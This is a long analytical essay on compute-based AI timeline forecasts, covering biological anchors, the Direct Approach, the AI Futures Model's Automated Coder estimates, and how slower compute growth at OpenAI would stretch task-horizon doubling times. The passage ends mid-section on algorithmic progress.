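Most compute-based timelines follow the same recipe. A forecaster decides how much effective compute a certain kind of AI would need, projects the effective compute of the largest training runs, and takes the date when the projection reaches the requirement. If R is the requirement, C is today's effective compute and g is its growth in orders of magnitude per year, the wait in years is

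t = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) / g

Suppose the largest run at the end of 2026 uses 10²⁷ FLOP, and the forecaster measures efficiency gains from that date. Fivefold annual growth in training compute adds 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency adds nearly 0.5, so g is about 1.2. A requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP would then be met 2.5 years later.

| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Date if g is 1.2 | Date if g is 0.6 |
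|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 10³⁰ | Mid-2029 | End of 2031 |
| 10³¹ | Spring 2030 | Summer 2033 |
| 10³³ | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |

If the estimated compute requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by ten months at the faster growth rate and by twenty at the slower one. Errors in the requirement therefore matter less when compute grows quickly, but estimates of it can be wrong by far more than a factor of ten.

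### Requirements based on the brain

The best-known example of this method is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, Cotra first estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much training a neural network would need before it could do as much useful computation.

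Nobody knows how to get from the first number to the second, so Cotra used several comparisons, or anchors. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists four: the computation in a human lifetime, the computation in all of evolution, the processing power of the brain, and the information in the genome. The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. GPT-4 used about twenty times as much in 2023 and did not transform the economy. The evolution anchor is many orders of magnitude higher, so the date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Cotra's best guess gave a 46% chance that enough compute would be available by 2050, and her own median for transformative AI was 2050.

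Her method assumes that the brain's computation can help us estimate how much compute it takes to train an AI. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* defends an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk. He argued that people who don't understand what produces intelligence can't estimate how much compute it requires, and that averaging several such estimates doesn't help. The failure of the lifetime anchor supports his objection. Someone who rejects the anchors can still use the rest of the method, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of AI 2027, kept the projection of effective compute but used his own estimates of the compute required.

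### A requirement based on scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) is based on how well a model predicts human text, not on comparisons with the brain. In its thought experiment, a judge reads a scientific paper and tries to work out whether a human expert or a language model wrote it. The better the model predicts human text, the more tokens the judge has to read to tell. If a whole paper isn't enough, the model can presumably do the work that goes into such a paper.

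Epoch AI uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose text people can't tell from human writing. A model's loss is E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms measure how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones. The number of tokens an ideal judge would need to tell the model's text from a human's is inversely proportional to that gap. Epoch AI guesses that people need about 53 times as many. It then calculates how much compute would shrink the gap enough to fool a human judge for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (an 80% interval).

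The estimate is weak because it depends so strongly on that guess. With Epoch AI's constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the gap is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β), or about 0.154, so the compute requirement is inversely proportional to the 6.5th power of the slowdown factor. If human judges are twice as slow as Epoch AI assumes, the requirement falls about 90-fold. Epoch AI took its range for the factor from an internal poll and calls the factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Its 15th and 85th percentiles are about 10 and 290, which correspond to compute requirements nearly ten orders of magnitude apart.

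Epoch AI also considers the requirement a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating people's writing. It therefore moves each requirement two sevenths of the way down towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰. The resulting median for transformative AI is 2029, with an 80% interval of 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI doesn't present these dates as its overall view. The method also predates reasoning models. They gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which a scaling law for text prediction doesn't cover.

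### Adding automation to the recipe

In the simple recipe, AI doesn't speed up research until it reaches the compute requirement. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE drop this assumption. According to the AI Futures Project, both set the compute requirement the same way Cotra does. They also divide AI research into many tasks and estimate the gap in effective compute between automating the first 20% of them and automating all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

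Suppose the gap between 20% and full automation is four orders of magnitude. At 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, crossing it takes 3.3 years. If partial automation raises the average rate to 1.8, it takes 2.2 years. The result depends on the size of the gap and on how much partial automation helps, and neither was measurable when Davidson built his model. His settings gave a median date for AGI of 2040. GATE's median settings give 2034, which is probably earlier than its assumptions imply because the model leaves out construction times.

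### How the AI Futures Model sets its requirement

The AI Futures Project considers benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's model extrapolates some measure of AI ability to the Automated Coder level, then estimates how much effective compute corresponds to that level.

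Since August 2026, the model has mainly displayed ability as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it treats as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute:

ECI = 161 + (15/g) × log₁₀(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is effective compute in August 2026, and g is its growth at that time, in orders of magnitude a year. The AI Futures Project put the best score that month at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. If g is 1.2, each order of magnitude of effective compute adds 12.5 points.

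The current level of compute therefore has almost no effect on the date. As long as effective compute keeps growing at its present rate, the formula reduces to 161 plus 15 points a year, whatever that rate is. If the forecaster's figure for g is too high, the calculated gain per order of magnitude is too low, and the two errors cancel. The compute forecast matters when growth speeds up or slows down. In Cotra's method, by contrast, a tenfold error in today's compute moves the date as much as a tenfold error in the requirement.

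The forecasters use three measures, or anchors, to decide what level of ability an Automated Coder needs.

The first is METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed. The two horizons are about ten doublings apart, or more than three years at four months per doubling. The shape of the trend affects the date even more. The model's default is that each doubling comes more easily than the last, because an AI that can outperform people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. With plain exponential growth instead, Kokotajlo's date moved from 2029 to 2034.

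The second anchor is the coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The forecasters give this anchor the most weight. The simple version, described by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo's estimates were a twofold speed-up in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a 20-fold speed-up for an Automated Coder:

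log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The next table varies his estimates.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2× | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4× | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The speed-ups in the first and last rows come from studies. METR found a speed-up of 1.04- to 1.2-fold early in 2026, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated a speed-up of about fourfold in an April survey, but people tend to overestimate such gains. The dates in these two rows are 14 to 20 months apart, depending on the doubling time, so measuring the speed-up better would narrow the forecast considerably. The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as AI automates more coding tasks.

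The third anchor is revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extrapolate the leading developer's revenue to the level they would expect when an Automated Coder arrives. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on prices, competition and how much compute a company uses to serve customers, and no obvious amount would indicate an Automated Coder. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and the forecasters assumed that growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At that rate, revenue would take 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold.

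Kokotajlo's estimates gave similar dates with all three anchors, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose all the numbers himself and the anchors all use the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, but they accept that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

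### How the dates moved

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

These are medians for the Automated Coder, and they include each forecaster's adjustments to the model's output. In December, for example, Lifland moved his date from late 2030 to 2032 because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data could slow progress. He attributes much of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to intuition about how much coding agents still need to improve.

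The December dates came after a large shift in the other direction. With Lifland's median settings, the model behind AI 2027 had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of automation before the milestone | 2 years |
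| Revised settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this change came from new evidence, which showed that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old model's settings implied. Nearly all the rest came from changes to the model. The old model left out diminishing returns to research, and a bug made AI's contribution too large in the years before the milestone. The revised compute projection and slower hiring together account for only a fifth of the change.

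New evidence mattered more in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added newly tested models and switched to METR's updated tasks. Lifland cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo cut his to 4. On a simple extrapolation, Lifland's change alone would make a date six years away about a year earlier. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of his shift came from a new judgement about the requirement, although new evidence had prompted it.

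The August changes were smaller and came mostly from remodelling, since the forecasters had added the coding speed-up and revenue anchors. Their ranges still differed widely, with Kokotajlo's 90th percentile at April 2030 and Lifland's at October 2070. This suggests that they disagree more about how likely the trends are to break than about the trends themselves.

The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), was a response to METR's study of Anthropic. Its authors expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median for this milestone was about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The milestone is more advanced than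 the Automated Coder, so the dates for the two aren't directly comparable.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. With overall progress 1.9 times as fast as before (METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible), the speed-up from AI is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

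Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations of research ability, staff productivity and Anthropic's automation figures give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result deserves less weight than the number of simulations might suggest. Filtering works well if the model is sound and only its starting settings were wrong, but METR's estimate was surprising enough to cast doubt on the model itself, and the forecasters could not establish why the model had been wrong.

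The main evidence for this shift was METR's estimate, not a new projection of compute. Anthropic's redactions make that estimate hard to check, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models also matter a great deal because, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the released models alone are also consistent with a single jump in early 2026 and no change in the underlying rate. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

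### How well have compute-based dates held up?

No one has built transformative AI or an Automated Coder, so none of the dates can be fully scored yet, but the inputs are easier to check.

Cotra forecast spending well. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was weaker. She assumed that the compute needed for a given ability would halve roughly every two to three years, a gain of about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. A threefold gain each year is 0.48 orders of magnitude, so the difference over the ten years to 2030 comes to 3.6 orders of magnitude.

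According to Hadshar, Cotra deliberately assumed slower algorithmic progress than had been measured on narrow benchmarks, because researchers can't directly optimise for an ability that no model has yet. Cotra also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. In 2022 she moved her median date from 2050 to 2040.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, concludes that Cotra's premises were impressively accurate but her date was about twenty years too late. Alexander, who also helped write AI 2027, gets the twenty-year error by assuming that AGI will arrive around 2030, which is still a forecast. A reader of the blog suggested that even if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable. This can't be tested,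 but it is a risk in any model with several inputs that depend on judgement.

Experienced forecasters did no better with the same method. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on other questions) predicted hardware prices, spending on the largest run and gains in training efficiency. Putting the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, lower than the 46% Cotra gave for 2050. Hadshar found that some of the tournament's short-term forecasts were already wrong by 2023, although participants made them two years after Cotra made hers.

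Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is a cleaner test of how much the inputs matter. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data moves the model's median from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A few years of data would therefore have moved a forecaster's date by about a decade, even if their views about the brain and automation had stayed the same.

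The Direct Approach forecast spending well. Epoch AI started from $61 million in 2023 and assumed that the cost of the largest run would grow 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year. That gives $370–730 million for 2025, which includes the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

Some much older forecasts based on the brain also look plausible. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. But in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar method to predict it for 2010, and he later changed his date to 2040. Failed forecasts like his first are easier to forget than ones that still look plausible.

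AI 2027 is more detailed, so its intermediate predictions can be graded. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. If progress continued at 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both dates fit a scenario in which the Automated Coder arrives about 20 months after publication in April 2025, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33.

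The average combines very different results. A critic pointed out in a discussion on Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, that in an earlier grading, which came out at 65%, AI's contribution to research speed was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that company revenue had since overtaken the prediction. In August, research speed was still well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it started. By November, METR's estimate put it five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's later events depend most on research speed, and a measure that can go from far behind to ahead in three months is too uncertain to support a precise date.

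Over the past 18 months, forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. The people who were too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

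### If compute isn't the main constraint

Some forecasters reject the first step of the recipe because they think today's methods lack something that more compute won't supply. When asked in October 2025 what the bottlenecks were for coding agents, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027's timelines, used his answer to support its earlier forecast that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected.

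Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, since developers have overcome many supposed limits in the past decade. He takes two more seriously. Models don't keep learning from experience as people do, and they need far more data to learn the same thing. He thinks developers may be only a few years from solving both, and that AI may be able to speed up research greatly even if they solve neither. Someone who disagrees has to predict when researchers will make a discovery, and a trend in compute is little help with that.

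A forecast can still include this doubt. Suppose someone believes there is a 40% chance that more compute and gradual improvements won't be enough, and that the missing discovery would take decades. The recipe then applies only to the other 60%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the recipe's own probability reaches 50/60, or about 83%, so the overall median is the recipe's 83rd percentile. With a distribution as wide as Lifland's in August 2026, that could delay the median by decades, even if every compute figure were right.

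Surveys of AI academics give much later dates than compute-based models, but the answers depend on the wording. In a 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. These milestones should be similar, so the gap between the answers makes them weak evidence against the earlier dates.

The objection with the most recent data comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), which argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messier. It compares forecasts with figures on how OpenAI's staff use AI in their research. From June to October, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Naam could be right even if progress on benchmarks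 has doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic.

If real work is harder than benchmarks by a constant amount, the forecaster can raise the compute requirement. In the example at the start of this section, a requirement 100 times larger would delay the date by 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, in which case a fixed correction would be too small. OpenAI's figures cover only a few months at one company, too short a period to tell whether the gap will keep growing.

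## How much would slower compute growth delay capabilities?

Limits on finance, chip manufacturing or a company's share of the world's chips may slow compute growth before 2030. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, November 2025) predicts that if compute growth halves, AI time horizons will also grow half as fast. The paper measures growth on a logarithmic scale, so half of fivefold yearly growth is about 2.2-fold (2.2 × 2.2 ≈ 5). From 2019 until the paper was written, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

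### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

They also assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

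growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles into steady growth as well. Were A to grow any faster, the bottom of the fraction would outrun the top and slow it down, and the reverse would happen if it grew more slowly. The two balance when

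growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

At recent rates of compute growth, A gets most of the way to this balance within months. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, both grow as fast as the total, which gives

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

The paper estimates γ at 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95. With these values, ten times the R&D compute would make the horizon about 7.7 times as long: a factor of 2.8 from the larger training run, multiplied by 2.7 from better algorithms. An earlier post on METR's data, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, put the figure at about five.

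Horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has, because OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons both rose along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic chart up to 2025. If γ had been falling, the horizon trend would not have stayed straight. But the two trends can't show that compute growth caused horizon growth. OpenAI's staff and revenue also grew over those years, and anything that grew steadily would fit the horizon trend as well. The causal claim comes from the assumptions about experiments and algorithms.

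Suppose the horizon doubles every four months while compute grows fivefold a year. If compute growth then falls to 2.2-fold, which was Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's stock of compute in 2025, the new doubling time is

4 × ln 5 / ln 2.2 ≈ 8.2 months

### Evidence from two model families

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so if γ is constant, a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should be a straight line. The team ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores.

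Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906), but the points levelled off at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the least that could have reached the same loss, given the best split between parameters and text, and R² rose to 0.949.

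The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two families, and is not presented as decisive. It also tests only the link between effective compute and the horizon. It doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, and nearly half of the predicted effect relies on that dependence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this work to attribute 46% of horizon growth to algorithms, with a range of 31% to 71%. If algorithms improved at the same pace regardless of compute growth, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only 27%, and a four-month doubling time would become 5.5 months instead of eight.

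The relative contributions of compute and algorithms to capabilities progress are poorly understood. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about twofold to 37-fold.

### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plans

To project compute for their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018, and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and then slows.

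In this slower-growth scenario, an AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for the same tasks at 80% reliability, but only two years for one-week tasks at 50% reliability. The scenario is meant to be primarily illustrative.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need happen after the slowdown. In the next table, the horizon doubles every four months for two years, then every 8.2 months.

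| Doublings still needed | Wait without a slowdown | Wait with a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 months | 16 months | None |
| 8 | 32 months | 40 months | 8 months |
| 12 | 48 months | 73 months | 25 months |
| 16 | 64 months | 106 months | 42 months |

Higher reliability has the same effect as longer tasks, because the 80% horizon needs more doublings to reach one month.

The delays could be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Each doubling of the horizon then takes more compute than the last, so more doublings fall in the period of slow growth. The estimated delay is therefore as sensitive to a small bend in 30 data points as it is to the choice of spending forecast.

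### Shifting chips, and adding researchers

A company whose total compute grows more slowly can still give more of it to training. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that AI companies might keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years in this way. The formula shows what that would gain. Suppose final training runs start at a tenth of R&D compute and grow fivefold a year, while the total grows 2.2-fold:

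| | Training share at year's end | Growth in experiment compute | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 23% | 1.9× | 5.7 months |
| Second year | 52% | 1.4× | 6.6 months |
| Third year | Over 100% | Impossible | – |

Without the shift, the doubling time would be 8.2 months from the start. The shift gives the company longer horizons for two years, but the company runs fewer experiments than it otherwise would, and then the full slowdown begins.

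Accounting for human labour also weakens the result. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on researchers as well as experiments, giving labour two-thirds of the weight. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Tadepalli uses faster staff growth, about 2.4-fold a year, which would reduce the cut to around 40%. Whitfill and colleagues add that a company short of money for chips would probably hire less too, which would bring the cut back to 50%.

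AI systems that do research could change this much more than hiring does. If total research labour, including AI labour, grew tenfold a year, the same formula would give a cut of only about 30%. Whitfill and colleagues exclude self-sustaining software progress by making experiment compute the only input to research in their main model, so their forecast applies only until that assumption fails.

### Did the rule survive the acceleration?

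Progress since 2023 has been too fast to fit a fixed ratio between horizon growth and compute growth. According to METR's data, which Tadepalli cites, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) but every 131 days from 2023 onwards (107 to 161). With a fixed ratio, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 11-fold a year to explain this 1.5-fold increase in the horizon's growth rate.

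There is no sign of that. Epoch AI still finds fivefold growth in training compute since 2020. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* reports that OpenAI's computing power, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Public data on training compute are sparse after early 2025, but the faster trend in horizons began before then.

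The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a similar result. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This comparison probably overstates the change because the two rates are for different kinds of model. But even the 90% acceleration Epoch AI found in April 2024 would have required compute to grow about 21-fold a year.

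Reinforcement learning is one possible explanation. Its share of training compute rose quickly, so the compute that mattered most for long tasks may have started growing faster even though total training compute did not. That would be a one-off gain, ending once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget. Reasoning models may instead have permanently increased how much capability each extra FLOP adds. Or the additional progress may come from something other than compute, such as AI assistance with research. METR's study of Anthropic supports this last explanation for the period since October 2025.

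These explanations imply quite different delays if compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year:

| Source of the acceleration | Doubling time if compute growth continues | Doubling time if it slows |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain that has ended | 6.4 months | 13 months |
| Each FLOP now buys more | 4.3 months | 8.8 months |
| Progress that doesn't depend on compute | 4.3 months | 6.5 months |

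The last row applies the proportional rule only to the older, slower part of the growth. That estimate is probably too optimistic if the additional progress comes from AI assistance, because AI systems doing research also need chips. In every row the slowdown lengthens the doubling time by at least half, so the acceleration casts more doubt on exact proportionality than on whether compute matters.

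The faster trend also changes which milestones a compute slowdown would delay. In November 2025, one-month tasks at 50% reliability were about six doublings away on the paper's trend. At 131 days each, six doublings would take just over two years, until early 2028. OpenAI's projected slowdown would barely have started by then, so most of the four-year delay for this milestone would disappear, though milestones several doublings further on would still be delayed.

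### OpenAI's larger plans

OpenAI has roughly doubled its spending plans since the forecast. In February 2026 it gave investors a compute target of around $600 billion by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation gives $856 billion, but warns that this figure also includes infrastructure and may cover more. In between, The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reported $665 billion for training and running models, and Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) reported $750 billion for data centres.

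The bank Bernstein instead estimated that OpenAI's disclosed contracts would cost $614 billion by 2030, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

Year-to-year growth in spending affects the time horizon more than total spending does. If OpenAI spent twice as much as planned in every year, its growth rates would stay the same, and by the formula its models' horizon would be only about 1.8 times as long at any later date. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company's computing costs had risen from roughly $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026), which works out to an average growth rate of 2.3-fold a year.

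In the next table, each plan starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at the steady rate that produces its total. Under the table's assumptions, each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute every year, and the horizon doubled every seven months while compute grew at its past rate.

| Spending, 2026–2030 | Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute per year | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
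| Past trend, 2017–2026 | 2.3× | 3.4× | 7 months |
| $600 billion | 1.45× | 2.2× | 11.1 months |
| $614 billion | 1.46× | 2.2× | 11.0 months |
| $665 billion | 1.50× | 2.2× | 10.6 months |
| $750 billion | 1.57× | 2.3× | 10.1 months |
| $856 billion | 1.64× | 2.5× | 9.6 months |

Even the largest plan implies a considerable slowdown. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a projection of $121 billion in compute spending by 2028. If that figure is for 2028 alone, growth would be 1.56-fold a year, which is in the middle of the table.

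However, OpenAI plans to increase its training spending much faster in 2027 than afterward. The Decoder gives its training costs as $32 billion in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027 and a total of nearly $440 billion through 2030. After doubling in 2027, spending would need to grow only about 1.3-fold a year to reach that total. The horizon would double about every eight months in 2027 and about every 13 months after that. So the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues found in the 2025 projection still begins around 2028, despite the larger budgets.

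OpenAI may not be able to spend this much. The $122 billion it raised in March is on track to run out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, so spending in later years depends on new funding. Bernstein's estimate also assumes every contract runs on schedule. Payments under those contracts peak at $184 billion in 2031, and growth beyond that would require contracts OpenAI has not disclosed.

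A slowdown at OpenAI would also matter less if a rival took the lead. Whitfill and colleagues focused on OpenAI because it had the most available data on both compute and time horizons, but the best model in 2030 could come from a company whose compute is growing faster.

### Other estimates of the delay

The LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model to compare a company that freezes its R&D compute and labour with one that cuts its R&D compute tenfold and then freezes both. The second company takes about six times as long to get from one capability milestone to another, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the factor is about five.

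The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company keeps its existing model and can go on finding better algorithms, which make the remaining compute more productive. In a simplified version, the slowdown factor is

N = (ρ × 10^φ)^(1/(1 + φ))

where ρ is the factor by which research effort falls and φ measures how quickly software improvements get harder. If they never got harder, the slowdown would equal the fall in research effort. If they got harder extremely quickly, it would approach the full factor of ten. For example, a 3.2-fold fall in research effort with φ equal to 1 gives a slowdown of 5.7. The post attributes most of the uncertainty to the current rate of software progress.

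The proportional rule is a poor guide to such a freeze. Taken literally, it implies that the horizon stops growing when compute does. But in the equation behind the rule, a fixed amount of experiment compute still produces improvements, at an ever slower rate.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models progress from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its calibration, the pace of progress at a given capability rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. Slower compute growth then has little effect at first, because the company's compute is still close to what it would have been. If growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, progress that would have taken two years takes about 2.6, compared with four under the proportional rule. Progress that would have taken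 five years takes about eight. Over longer periods, the ratio of the slower time to the original time approaches two, as in the proportional rule.

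## Can automated research make up for scarce compute?

Automated research could make up for a shortage of chips if AI systems can raise algorithmic efficiency without running more experiments. Effective compute would then keep growing after growth in the chip supply slowed, and compute forecasts would be a poor guide to AI timelines. If every improvement takes more experiments or a larger training run, the chip supply will soon limit progress even with automated research. The proportional rule, under which halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons, assumes that experiments limit progress.

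The answer also depends on how much software already contributes. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, algorithms account for 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, they account for 59%. Some published estimates fall below this range and others above it.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

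*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the best-known estimate, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

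Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and used it to estimate algorithmic progress too. They assume that

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

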